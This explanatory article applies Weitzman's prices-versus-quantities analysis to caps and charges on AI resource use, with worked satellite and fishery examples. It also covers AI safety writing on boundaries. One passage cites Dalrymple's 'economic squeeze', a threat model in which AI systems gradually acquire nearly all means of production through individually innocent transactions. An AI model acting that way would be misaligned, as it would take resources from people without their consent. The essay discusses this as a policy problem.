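# Capping or charging for AI resource use when the value of the resource is uncertain

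## Caps, charges and shares on resources that nobody owns

Caps, charges and shares are rules about how much of a resource someone may take, and on what terms. A cap limits the quantity, like a quota on a fishery. A charge is a fixed payment for each unit, like a carbon tax. A share is a percentage of the resource, or of the gains from it, that goes to other people, like a royalty on oil. Governments use all of these, usually without knowing exactly what the resource is worth or how much damage its use will do. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a cap or a charge works better under such uncertainty, and his answer is still the natural place to start. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI) because companies that run AI systems now want very large amounts of resources that other people also need, some of which nobody owns.

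Nobody owns low Earth orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of outer space as their territory, so no state can sell room there. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). About 16,700 working satellites circle the Earth today, according to figures from the tracking platform Orbital Radar cited in Hanna Ziady's CNN article *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres* (2026), so the full network would have about sixty times as many.

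The approval is itself a cap, though a loose one. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX applied for up to one million satellites, and the FCC set the limit at that number, so the cap restricts nobody. The licence conditions even encourage launches. Ziady reports that SpaceX must have 100,000 satellites up by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038, and TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* (2026) adds that missing a deadline could void the authorisation. Regulators set such deadlines to stop companies from holding licences they don't use. Still, if SpaceX found in 2034 that its satellites lost money, it would have some reason to launch more anyway to keep its authorisation.

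A tighter cap of, say, 200,000 would stop SpaceX at that number however profitable the next satellite would be. Under a charge of, say, $2 million per satellite, SpaceX would choose the number itself, launching every satellite that it expected to earn at least $2 million more than it cost. Under a share, SpaceX might hand over a fifth of its profits, or every fifth orbital slot. Because SpaceX would still keep four fifths of the profit on each satellite, a share of the profits wouldn't by itself reduce the number it launched, but it would change who gains from them.

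People have proposed similar rules for AI more generally. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a cap with allowances that companies can buy and sell. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours a charge on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, over a charge on the computing operations behind them. It argues that under a tax on computing, a company that halved the computing it needs for a thousand tokens would also halve its tax, although those tokens would displace as much economic value as before. The unit matters for orbit too. A limit on the number of satellites treats a satellite at 500 kilometres like one at 1,000, where debris stays up far longer.

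### What rules about boundaries leave out

An AI system that leaves other people and their belongings alone might still need rules for using resources that nobody owns. Some AI safety researchers have tried to make the idea of leaving others alone precise. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, in a way that doesn't depend entirely on the system's own opinion. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. Each has an inside, which is what a rule about boundaries protects. His list includes the high seas only as the international waters on the far side of a state's border.

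Researchers who want to use boundaries for AI safety have noticed that boundaries don't protect everything people need. In the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and had about £50 million from the British government for his safety programme, agreed that protecting boundaries would not be enough. Clean water and clean air, for example, would probably need rules of their own. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked whether an AI would pierce your boundary if it destroyed all your food sources but never touched your body. Someone who appears to be Dalrymple replied "Almost surely not", and said this was why he would add positive goals such as food, water and a breathable atmosphere. Another commenter suggested extending the boundary to include property rights. That would protect a farmer's field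 but not a stock of fish in the open ocean, which has no owner.

The same gap appears in a proposal about much more powerful systems. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI whose only job is to keep the peace between countries. He had to give it a separate duty to prevent premature claims to space, and he says he has not worked out how space should later be opened to claims. One commenter explained that this part is harder than the rest because countries whose talks fail on Earth can fall back on present property rights without war, while nothing similar exists for unclaimed resources. Critch relies on boundaries to provide this kind of fallback, a home that each party can return to when a negotiation breaks down.

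Another difficulty is that many small acts can add up to a large harm. *AI Neorealism* (2022), also by Dalrymple, describes an "economic squeeze", in which AI systems acquire nearly all means of production through a long series of transactions, each innocent on its own. A rule applied to each transaction separately would permit them all. Starmind raises a somewhat similar problem. A boundary rule presumably forbids crashing a satellite into someone else's, because that damages property. It's much less clear that the rule forbids launching the 400,000th satellite, which only makes collisions a little more likely and the night sky a little brighter.

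None of these writers proposes a cap or a charge to fill the gap. We infer from what they leave out that an AI system needs some default for how much it may take of what nobody owns. Handing out titles to orbits and fish stocks could bring them under boundary rules, but it would still involve a cap, because someone would have to decide how much each claimant gets.

### What one more unit is worth, and what it costs others

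Economists judge whether a limit is too tight or too loose by looking at one unit of the resource at a time. Here, the acquirer is the AI system or company that takes the resource, and the rule-setter is whoever sets the rule. The rule-setter could be a government, a treaty body or the designer of an AI system, who can write a limit into the system's objective.

The marginal value of the resource is what one more unit is worth to the acquirer, minus the acquirer's own costs. It normally falls as the acquirer takes more. For example, SpaceX's early satellites would serve the customers who pay most for computing, and later ones would serve customers who pay less. The steepness of this fall is v.

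The marginal harm is what everyone else loses when the acquirer takes one more unit, including the value of leaving that unit alone. Objectors to Starmind told the FCC about collisions, failed disposals and the danger of casualties, the Los Angeles Times reports, and the American Astronomical Society warned of bright objects in the night sky, radio emissions that threaten sensitive instruments and air pollution from launches and re-entries. Marginal harm normally rises as the acquirer takes more, at a slope d. One reason is crowding, since the tenth satellite in an orbital band can hit nine others and the hundred-thousandth can hit 99,999.

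The best quantity lies where the two curves cross. Up to that point, each additional satellite benefits SpaceX more than it costs others, and past it the cost to others is larger. This comparison counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, which readers may well dispute, but it keeps the problem simple enough to solve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first satellite is worth $10 million to SpaceX, and that each further 100,000 satellites lower the worth of the next one by $1 million. With no rule, SpaceX would launch a million satellites, at which point another would be worth nothing. Suppose also that the first satellite does $2 million of harm to others, and that the harm from the next one rises by $1 million with each further 100,000. At 400,000 satellites, the worth of one more to SpaceX and the harm it does to others are both $6 million.

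Nobody has these numbers in 2026. Ziady notes that SpaceX warned investors before its June share sale that orbital data centres rely on "unproven" technologies and might never be profitable. Yet in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX told the FCC about surging demand and unprecedented computing power. Amazon, a rival, doubted that SpaceX could build the data centres at all. A rule-setter has to work from statements like these, made by companies with a stake in the outcome. Weitzman points out that under both caps and charges, self-interested producers have a reason to distort what they say about their costs before the rule is in place.

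The acquirer later learns more than the rule-setter, though. The FCC fixed its number in 2026, and SpaceX expects to launch its first computing satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* (2026). By the time SpaceX decides on the 400,000th, it will know from its own accounts what a satellite earns. In Weitzman's model, too, the rule-setter fixes the rule, then the acquirer learns its own value and decides how much to take. Weitzman says the problem would vanish if the rule-setter could keep adjusting the rule and the acquirer responded at once, but he assumes that people have to live with a rule for some time.

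### Weitzman's starting point

In Weitzman's model, a planner wants a certain quantity of a commodity to be produced, and Weitzman covers pollution by treating clean air as the commodity. When someone takes an unowned resource, the commodity is the part they leave alone. In the model's terms, the cost of an extra unit of empty orbit is what SpaceX loses by not launching a satellite, and the benefit is the harm that everyone else avoids.

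| Weitzman's term | Meaning for an unowned resource |
|---|---|
| Quantity of the commodity | Units the acquirer leaves untouched |
| Marginal cost | Marginal value the acquirer gives up |
| Marginal benefit | Marginal harm that others avoid |
| Slope of marginal cost, C″ | v |
| Slope of marginal benefit, B″ | −d |
| Quantity instrument | Cap |
| Price instrument | Charge |

His price is a payment to the producer for each unit of clean air, whereas a charge is a payment by the acquirer for each unit it takes. The two differ in who ends up with the money, but not in their effect on the decision to launch the next satellite. SpaceX is $6 million worse off for launching it whether it pays a $6 million fee or forgoes a $6 million reward.

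If the rule-setter knows both curves exactly, it can calculate the best quantity to allow. Let marginal value be a − vq and marginal harm be c + dq, where q is the quantity taken, a is the value of the first unit and c is the harm it does. The curves cross at q* = (a − c)/(v + d). The rule-setter can cap the quantity at q*, or it can set a charge per unit of p* = a − vq*. The acquirer will keep taking units as long as each is worth more than the charge, so it will stop at q*. In the example, a cap of 400,000 satellites and a charge of $6 million per satellite lead to the same number of satellites. Any other cap that binds also has a matching charge, so a rule-setter with full knowledge has no reason, on these grounds, to prefer either.

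The result holds only if marginal value falls as the acquirer takes more. If every extra satellite made the rest of the network more valuable, no charge would make SpaceX stop at 400,000, because it would launch either as many as it could or none. Weitzman acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that such increasing returns are sometimes why an activity needs regulating.

Weitzman remarks that the average Western economist has at least a vague preference for prices, while the typical non-economist leans toward direct control of quantities. He thinks neither preference has any general basis, but he argues mostly against the economists' preference. Economists like to say that a price gets a given total produced at the least cost, but he replies that this is of secondary interest if the total is wrong. If a rescue needs a certain number of flights, ordering airlines to supply them, even wastefully,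 is better than offering a price for planes and seeing how many turn up. Finding the right price also takes the same information as finding the right quantity. He observes that companies almost never use internal prices to run their own departments, and that Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and gave it up. He concedes that this last point is weaker than it looks, because departments affect each other in ways that separate firms may not. Practical matters such as monitoring or politics can still decide a particular case.

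Any general difference between a cap and a charge must therefore come from what the rule-setter doesn't know. If the rule-setter in the example has misjudged the demand for computing, and the first satellite is worth $14 million to SpaceX instead of $10 million, the best number of satellites is 600,000. SpaceX still launches 400,000 under the cap, but it launches 800,000 under the $6 million charge, because the charge doesn't rise with the harm. If the first satellite is worth only $6 million, the best number is 200,000, and SpaceX launches 400,000 under the cap and none under the charge. Both rules are off by 200,000 satellites in each case, but only because the two curves in the example are equally steep.

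## How Weitzman's comparison works

Weitzman's 1974 result also covers cases where one curve is steeper than the other, unlike in the satellite example. The derivation needs only school algebra and one small example, again with invented numbers.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to run its fishing fleet on the high seas, where nobody owns the fish. The first tonne the fleet catches in a day is worth $100 to the company after costs. Each further tonne is worth $1 less than the one before, because the boats have to go farther to find it. The first tonne also costs everyone else $20, mainly because other fleets will find fewer fish. Each further tonne does 25 cents more harm than the one before if the stock is plentiful, and $4 more if it is depleted.

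The rule-setter can only estimate these curves. The price of fish is equally likely to turn out $10 a tonne higher or $10 lower than the rule-setter expects, which shifts the value of every tonne by $10. So the marginal value is a + θ − vq, where q is the catch in tonnes a day, a is 100, v is 1, and θ (theta) is the shock of plus or minus 10. The marginal harm is h + η + dq, where h is 20 (the harm of the first unit, which the earlier formula called c), d is 0.25 or 4, and η (eta) is the rule-setter's error about the harm. Both θ and η average zero, and they are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The variance of θ, written σ², is the average of θ², which is 100 here.

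The rule-setter fixes a daily cap or a charge per tonne before anyone knows the shocks. The company then learns θ and decides how much to catch.

### The best cap and the best charge

The total gain from a catch is its value to the company minus the harm to everyone else. The charge itself drops out of this sum, because it only moves money from the company to whoever collects it. Adding up the difference between marginal value and marginal harm over all q tonnes gives a total gain of

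(a − h + θ − η)q − (v + d)q²/2.

Under a cap, q is the same whatever the shocks turn out to be. The shocks average zero, so the average gain is (a − h)q − (v + d)q²/2. The best cap maximizes this average at q = (a − h)/(v + d), which is 80/1.25 = 64 tonnes a day for the plentiful stock and 80/5 = 16 tonnes a day for the depleted one.

Under a charge of p per tonne, the fleet keeps fishing until the next tonne is worth p to the company. That happens when a + θ − vq = p, so the catch is (a + θ − p)/v. This equals m + θ/v, where m = (a − p)/v is the average catch. The rule-setter controls only m, through the charge. If the price of fish is $10 higher than expected, the fleet will catch ten tonnes more than average, whatever the charge.

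Putting m + θ/v into the formula for the total gain and averaging over the shocks gives

(a − h)m − (v + d)m²/2 + [σ²/v − (v + d)σ²/2v²].

The part before the square bracket is the average gain from a cap of m tonnes. The bracket doesn't contain m, so the best average catch is still 64 tonnes for the plentiful stock and 16 for the depleted one. A charge of p = a − vm produces that average catch, which means $36 a tonne for the plentiful stock and $84 for the depleted one.

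The bracket is therefore the whole difference between the best charge and the best cap. It simplifies to

Δ = σ²(v − d)/2v².

Δ is the average daily advantage of a charge over a cap. It is positive when the marginal value is steeper than the marginal harm, and negative when it is less steep. With the plentiful stock, Δ is 100 × 0.75/2 = $37.50, so the charge is better. With the depleted stock, Δ is 100 × (−3)/2 = −$150, so the cap is better.

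The formula above is Weitzman's equation (20), which he calls the fundamental result of his paper. In his notation it is Δ ≈ σ²B″/2C″² + σ²/2C″. Replacing C″ with v and B″ with −d, as in the earlier table of his terms, gives σ²/2v − dσ²/2v².

The term σ²/2v is the company's average gain from being able to fish more on days when fish prices are high and less when they are low. In the example, it is $50 a day for either stock. The term dσ²/2v² is the extra harm from a varying catch, since days with large catches add more harm than days with small ones avoid. It is $12.50 a day for the plentiful stock and $200 a day for the depleted one.

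### What the fleet does when the price of fish changes

We can reach the same result by comparing each instrument with the ideal catch, which is the one that someone who knew θ in advance would choose. If the rule-setter's estimate of the harm is correct, so that η is zero, the ideal catch is (a + θ − h)/(v + d). Weitzman considers having the rule-setter announce this whole schedule, with a different quantity for each possible θ, but rejects the idea because the schedule would be too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. He adds that often only the producer knows θ. The ideal catch is therefore only a benchmark here, and a later section covers schedules that are richer than a single cap or charge.

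| Stock | Shock to value | Ideal catch | Catch under the cap | Catch under the charge | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (d = 0.25) | +10 | 72 | 64 | 74 | $40 | $2.50 |
| Plentiful (d = 0.25) | −10 | 56 | 64 | 54 | $40 | $2.50 |
| Depleted (d = 4) | +10 | 18 | 16 | 26 | $10 | $160 |
| Depleted (d = 4) | −10 | 14 | 16 | 6 | $10 | $160 |

Each loss is the area of a triangle. Suppose the stock is plentiful and the price of fish is high. The cap stops the fleet at 64 tonnes, eight short of the ideal. The 65th tonne would be worth about $10 more to the company than it would cost others, and the difference falls to zero at the 72nd, so the loss is half of 8 × 10, or $40. Under the $36 charge, the fleet goes two tonnes past the ideal. The last tonne does $2.50 more harm than it is worth to the company, so the loss is half of 2 × 2.50, or $2.50.

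With the depleted stock, the charge leads to much larger errors. When fish prices are high, the fleet pays the $84 a tonne and catches 26 tonnes, the last of which is worth $84 to the company and does $124 of harm. When prices are low, the fleet stops at six tonnes, although another tonne would be worth about $84 and do only about $44 of harm. The $160 loss is about a quarter of the $650 a day that the ideal catches would yield on average. With the plentiful stock, the cap is the wrong instrument, but it loses only $40 of the $2,600 a day that the ideal catches yield on average.

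In general, the catch is wrong by θ/(v + d) tonnes under the cap. Under the charge it is wrong by θ/v − θ/(v + d), which equals θ/(v + d) multiplied by d/v. The loss grows with the square of the error, because the base and height of the triangle both grow in proportion to the error. For shocks to the company's value, the loss under the charge divided by the loss under the cap is therefore (d/v)². This ratio is 1/16 for the plentiful stock and 16 for the depleted one, as in the table.

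### Why the slopes decide

Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a fixed price keeps marginal cost steady and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity lets marginal cost vary. In the fishing example, a charge keeps the value of the last tonne equal to the charge, and a cap keeps the number of tonnes the same.

If the harm of each tonne hardly depends on how many tonnes the fleet has already caught, the rule-setter can set a charge equal to that harm in advance. When d is zero, for example, every tonne does $20 of harm. A $20 charge would then always lead to the ideal catch, because the company knows the price of fish and would stop when the next tonne was worth less than $20. A cap would be wrong whenever the price of fish differed from what the rule-setter expected.

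If the harm rises steeply, the ideal catch changes little when the price of fish changes. For the depleted stock, it ranges only from 14 to 18 tonnes, so a cap of 16 is always within 2 tonnes of the ideal. Under a fixed charge, the company would raise or lower its catch by ten tonnes as the price changed, as if each tonne did $84 of harm no matter how many it caught.

The slope of the marginal value matters because it determines how strongly the company responds. If v were 10, perhaps because the fleet had few boats and catching a little more would be very expensive, a $10 rise in the price of fish would add only one tonne to the catch. Δ for the depleted stock would be $3 a day in favour of the charge, so the choice would hardly matter. Weitzman says that other considerations should decide in such cases. When v is close to zero, a small error in the charge changes the catch enormously. This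 may be the usual situation for some AI acquirers, as a later section discusses.

The size of the uncertainty doesn't affect which instrument is better. Doubling the typical shock makes Δ four times as large but doesn't change its sign. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, point this out in their own version of the model, which compares pollution taxes and standards. In principle, then, a rule-setter that knows which curve is steeper could choose the better instrument without knowing how uncertain it is. It would still need an estimate of σ² to know how much the choice matters.

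Weitzman suggests using Δ as a benchmark for other considerations. With the depleted stock, the charge would be preferable only if it had other advantages, such as cheaper enforcement, worth more than $150 a day. Such considerations can also favour quantities. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. A charge per unit of pollution would be hard to collect because it is very hard to measure how much seeps into the ground, but it is fairly easy to check that a mine has installed a certain technology.

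### Errors about the harm

Now suppose that the price of fish is exactly as expected, but the rule-setter underestimates the harm by $10 a tonne, perhaps because the fish breed more slowly than it thought. For the plentiful stock, the ideal catch falls from 64 tonnes to 56. The fleet still catches 64 under the cap. It also catches 64 under the $36 charge, because the company compares the value of a tonne with the charge, and neither has changed. The loss is $40 either way. For the depleted stock, the fleet catches 16 tonnes under both instruments, against an ideal of 14, and the loss is $10.

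Adar and Griffin describe a basic asymmetry between uncertainty about a firm's costs and uncertainty about the damage its pollution does to others. The firm's cost curve determines how it responds to a tax. The damage doesn't affect what the firm does under a tax or a standard, so a mistake about the damage leads to the same pollution under both.

This remains true when both shocks occur together, as long as they are independent. Suppose the price of fish and the harm are each $10 higher or lower than expected, with all four combinations equally likely. For the plentiful stock, the average loss is $80 under the cap and $42.50 under the charge. For the depleted stock, it is $20 under the cap and $170 under the charge. The error about harm adds the same amount to the loss under both instruments ($40 for the plentiful stock and $10 for the depleted one), so the differences between them are still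 $37.50 and $150. For this reason, Weitzman's 2018 paper leaves uncertainty about benefits out of the model.

Errors about harm still matter. In the plentiful case they cause as much loss as the cap's errors about value, and choosing between a cap and a charge doesn't reduce them. Within this model, only a better estimate of the harm would help, by improving the level at which either the cap or the charge is set. But if harm tended to be high when fish were expensive, the error about harm would affect the choice. The next section covers such correlated shocks.

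### What the result assumes

Weitzman treats the shocks as independent because they usually have different sources. The cost of cleaning the air depends on technology, for instance, while the benefit of clean air depends partly on the weather. In the fishing example, the price of fish in the shops probably has little to do with how fast a particular stock breeds. But the assumption can easily fail, because a shortage of fish could both raise the price and make each remaining fish more valuable to the stock.

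The rule-setter must also predict how the acquirer will respond to a charge. Weitzman assumes that the acquirer maximises its own gain and knows its own costs when it acts. Adar and Griffin show that a risk-averse firm that must decide before it knows its costs will generally not choose the quantity at which its expected marginal cost equals the price. A rule-setter that expected it to do so would set the wrong charge. The calculation for the cap assumes that the cap restricts the acquirer every day. In the example it does, because without a rule the fleet would catch 90 or 110 tonnes.

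The rule also has to stay fixed for a time, because constant adjustment would remove the difference between a price and a cap. For climate policy, Weitzman (2018) imagines a cycle of perhaps five to ten years, after which the regulator starts again with new estimates. He restricts the regulator to one fixed number because such rules are simple and common, and he admits that he has no deeper reason. Later work, such as *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (2026), drops this restriction.

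Finally, Δ measures only the difference in average gains, not how much the gains vary, which can matter even when Δ is zero. If both slopes are 1, the best cap is 40 tonnes and the best charge is $60. With the same shocks as before, the average gain is $1,600 a day under either instrument. On the worst days, when fish are cheap and the harm is high, the gain is $800 under the cap and $900 under the charge, because the fleet catches only 30 tonnes under the charge. The economist Schlee proves more generally that when expected gains are equal, a planner who is averse enough to risk will prefer a charge, even though the total gain has a higher variance under a charge.

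### The dispute over the approximation

The example uses straight lines and shocks that move a line up or down without tilting it. Under these assumptions, which Adar and Griffin also make, the formula for Δ is exact. Weitzman also allowed curved lines, but assumed that the uncertainty about marginal cost was small enough for straight lines to approximate them well near the best quantity.

James Malcomson challenged this step in *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations* (1978), and Weitzman answered him in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* with *Reply to "Prices vs. Quantities"* (1978). According to Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, the reply models a different kind of shock, a random number that divides the slope of marginal cost. In the fleet example, the rule-setter would be unsure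 how quickly the cost of catching each extra tonne rises as the catch grows, and therefore how strongly the company would respond to a charge.

Weitzman considered uncertain slopes in a 1974 footnote and found that they favour quantities. Suppose the fleet is equally likely to change its catch by half a tonne or one and a half tonnes for each dollar, whatever the price of fish. The extra harm from the variable catch is then a quarter greater than if the response were always one tonne. With both slopes equal to 1 on average, Δ would fall from zero to −$12.50 a day, so the cap would be slightly better.

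Other economists have used different kinds of shock. Adar and Griffin multiply the whole marginal cost by a random number, which they think fairly realistic because the most expensive ways of cutting pollution are also the least certain. The better instrument then depends on the full distribution of the shock as well as on the curves, so they advise trying several distributions. Hoel and Karp see no reason to think one form of uncertainty more realistic than another, and say that economists had preferred shocks that move the whole line because the mathematics was easier. When they fitted their model to estimates for global warming, taxes were better than quotas under both forms, but how much the choice mattered differed. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, combined curved lines with multiplied shocks. They conclude that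 Weitzman was largely correct, but warn that a price might even produce a net loss when costs are very uncertain.

The rule about slopes has held up fairly well, but the size of Δ is less reliable, especially when shocks are large. In the fishing example, suppose the price of fish is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 below expectations to $40 above. For the depleted stock, the formula makes the cap better by $800 a day. But it counts negative catches on days when fish are so cheap that the fleet would stay in port. Setting those catches to zero and adjusting the charge accordingly reduces the cap's advantage to about $240 a day.

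If the price of fish could only be exactly $40 higher or $40 lower, the charge would be better than the cap. The rule-setter could charge $116, which leads to the ideal catch of 24 tonnes when the price is high and to no fishing when it is low. The average loss would be $80 a day, compared with $160 under the best cap. This reversal depends on having only two possible prices, because the rule-setter can then fit the charge perfectly to one of them. A rule-setter might face a similar situation with a new technology that will either succeed or fail. If orbital data centres never make money, for instance, SpaceX may launch few satellites under any rule.

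## What exactly is unknown: private value, harm to others or the size of the stock

A rule-setter that doesn't know what an unowned resource is worth may be missing one of several facts. It may not know how much the acquirer will earn from each unit, in which case the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal harm determine whether a cap or a charge is better. It may not know how much other people will lose, which affects that choice only if the harm tends to rise or fall with the acquirer's gains. Or it may not know how much of the resource exists. The size of a fish stock affects both how easily a fleet can catch the next tonne and how much the loss of that tonne matters to others. In the best-known model of uncertain stock size, a charge is better than a cap even when the slopes alone would favour the cap.

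### When value and harm rise together

Weitzman dealt with correlated shocks in a footnote to his 1974 paper. In the acquirer's terms, his formula is

Δ = [σ²(v − d) − 2v·cov(θ, η)] / 2v².

The new term, cov(θ, η), is the covariance of the two shocks, which here equals the average of θ times η. It is positive if harm tends to be higher than expected when value is, and negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions. If the shocks are independent, it is zero and the formula is the same as before.

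The extra term arises because, under a charge, the company catches θ/v more tonnes when its value is θ higher. If harm is also higher on those days, the extra tonnes do more damage than the rule-setter allowed for, by cov(θ, η)/v on average.

In the fishing example, suppose each tonne the AI-run fleet takes reduces other fleets' catch by half a tonne. When the price of fish is $10 higher than expected, a tonne is worth $10 more to the company, and catching it costs the other fleets $5 more. The covariance is then 50. For the plentiful stock, where d is 0.25, Δ falls from $37.50 a day in favour of the charge to $12.50 a day in favour of the cap.

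The ideal catch now changes less with the price. It is 68 tonnes when the price is high and 60 when it is low, instead of 72 and 56. The cap of 64 tonnes is therefore wrong by four tonnes either way and loses $10 a day. Under the $36 charge, the fleet still catches 74 or 54 tonnes, because the company ignores the other fleets' losses. The catch is then wrong by six tonnes either way, which loses $22.50 a day.

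A small correlation is enough to change the answer. Suppose that harm rises by b dollars, on average, for each dollar by which the value exceeds expectations, so that b is cov(θ, η)/σ². The cap is better whenever b is more than half of (1 − d/v), which is 37.5 cents for the plentiful stock. Because d isn't negative, this threshold is never more than 50 cents, so if b is above 50 cents, the cap is better even when each tonne does the same harm as the one before. With independent shocks, a charge was ideal when the harm per tonne was constant. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, makes a similar point about pollution. When costs and damage are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy.

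Economists mostly overlooked the footnote. According to Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, a chapter about her mentor, the usual lesson people took from Weitzman was that uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the choice between a price and a quantity limit. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that this lesson can be badly wrong. He found that, with plausible numbers, correlation between uncertain benefits and costs can make a quantity limit better where the standard recommendation is a price. He thought the opposite reversal less likely.

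Bennear describes both reversals as possible under reasonable levels of correlation. The formula gives some support to Stavins's more cautious view. For the depleted fish stock, where d is 4, the charge would be better than the cap only if harm fell by more than $1.50 for each $1 rise in value. A switch from the charge to the cap never needs harm to rise by more than 50 cents for each $1 rise in value. But if marginal harm were only slightly steeper than marginal value, a weak negative correlation would be enough to favour the charge.

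### Why unowned resources may fit this case

The harm from taking one more unit of an unowned resource includes the value other people would have got from it. If they would have used it much as the acquirer does, news that raises its value to the acquirer also raises the harm to them. Suppose a company's AI system mines an asteroid that other companies could reach later. If the price of the metal rises by $10 a kilogram and stays there, each kilogram is worth $10 more to the company and about $10 more to whoever would have come next. The case for leaving some of the ore to others is as strong as before, so the ideal quantity doesn't change. A cap remains right, while a fixed charge leads the company to take more. In the fishing example, equal shocks to value and harm would make the cap better than the charge by $62.50 a day for the plentiful stock.

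An owner would respond by raising the price. When more people want land in a town, landowners there ask for more, and a buyer has to outbid the others. Nobody raises the price of an unowned resource, and a charge that a rule-setter fixed years earlier doesn't rise with demand.

In the earlier satellite example, the two curves were equally steep and neither instrument was better. Suppose that when the first satellite is worth $4 million more to SpaceX than expected, each satellite also does $1 million more harm, because rivals would have earned more from the same room in orbit. The ideal number of satellites is then 550,000 instead of 600,000. The cap of 400,000 is 150,000 too low, while under the $6 million charge SpaceX launches 800,000, which is 250,000 too many. If the first satellite is worth $4 million less than expected and each does $1 million less harm, the ideal is 250,000. The cap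 is again closer, at 150,000 too high, while under the charge SpaceX launches nothing.

Not all harm works this way. A bright night sky is presumably no worse for astronomers when the price of computing rises. The acquirer's gains can also rise for reasons specific to it. If SpaceX alone found a cheaper way to build satellites, its satellites would be worth more to it, but the orbital space they occupy wouldn't become more valuable to companies that still had the old costs. A charge handles such a surprise better than a cap does. A rule-setter therefore needs to know whether the uncertainty is mostly about the acquirer or about a market in which others also want the resource. For an unproven business such as orbital computing, it could easily be both.

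### When nobody knows how many fish there are

Value and harm can also move in opposite directions, for example when the size of a fish stock changes. In *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (Weitzman, 2002), the regulator has to choose between a fee for each fish landed and a quota on the total catch before it knows how many young fish will join the stock. According to *Prices versus Quantities* (Hansen, Jensen and Russell, 2006), the fishers in Weitzman's model see the actual stock before they decide how much to catch. As they fish, the remaining fish become harder to find, so each tonne earns less than the one before. The fish they leave in the sea breed and provide later catches.

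Weitzman also assumes that the profit on the next tonne depends only on how many fish are still in the sea, not on how many the fleet has already caught that season. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next tonne earns $1 for every thousand tonnes still in the sea, so it earns $100 when 100,000 tonnes remain. Left in the sea, that tonne is worth $180 in future catches, minus $2 for every thousand tonnes remaining. At 60,000 tonnes, it is worth $60 whether caught or left, so the fleet should stop there, however many fish there were at the start.

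If the stock at the start of the season is equally likely to be 80,000, 100,000 or 120,000 tonnes, the best fee is $60 a tonne and the best quota is 40,000 tonnes.

| Stock at the start (tonnes) | Ideal catch | Stock left under the fee | Stock left under the quota | Loss under the fee | Loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $0 | $0 |
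| 120,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

Under the fee, the fleet stops when the next tonne earns only $60, which happens when 60,000 tonnes remain. The regulator doesn't need to know the stock's size, because fishers can tell from their own costs when fish have become scarce. Under the quota, the fleet catches 40,000 tonnes every season, which is too many when fish are scarce and too few when they are plentiful.

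The fee is better in this example even though the harm is twice as steep as the value, which would favor a quota if only the price of fish were uncertain. A stock 20,000 tonnes larger than expected makes the next tonne worth $20 more to the fleet for any given catch and makes its loss $40 less harmful. The covariance is therefore −2σ², and Δ is positive. In a straight-line version of the model like this one, the fee is better whatever the slopes are, because a larger stock always has both effects.

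Weitzman said that his conclusions went strongly against conventional wisdom. Johannesen and Skonhoft (2009), in *Growth and Measurement Uncertainty in an Unregulated Fishery*, replied that the result was "not a big surprise", since fishers know more than the regulator and adjust their catch accordingly. They compare it with earlier models. Reed showed in 1979 that a regulator who sees the stock before setting the catch should leave the same number of fish every season. Clark and Kirkwood found that this is no longer the best policy when the regulator must decide before knowing the stock. In Weitzman's model, a fee lets a regulator who doesn't know the stock achieve the result that Reed's informed regulator would choose.

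A lot depends on whether fishers know more about the stock than the regulator does, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that this isn't clear. A fisher learns about the stock during the season from the boat's own catches, which depend heavily on luck. The regulator can collect and process data from the whole fishery, and may start the season with a better estimate than any fisher has.

They also found that Weitzman's proof fails if profit depends on the size of the catch as well as on the stock, for example because boats cost more to run near full capacity. The ideal number of fish to leave then varies with the starting stock, and no single fee can achieve it every season. They couldn't prove that a fee would still be better, but they didn't find a clear counterexample either. In the example, suppose that every thousand tonnes already caught reduces the profit on the next tonne by $1. The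 ideal stock to leave is then 65,000, 70,000 or 75,000 tonnes, depending on the starting stock. The best fee leaves 60,000, 70,000 or 80,000, and the best quota leaves 50,000, 70,000 or 90,000. When the stock differs from expectations, the fee loses a ninth as much as the quota.

### Fisheries where scarcity doesn't raise costs

Herring swim in dense shoals, so they are easy to catch even when few are left. Cod are usually spread over a wide area and become harder to find as their numbers fall. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, use this difference to work out when Weitzman's 1974 formula applies to fishing. They assume that the regulator knows how the stock grows but is unsure of the fishers' costs, and they consider only catches that the stock can sustain year after year.

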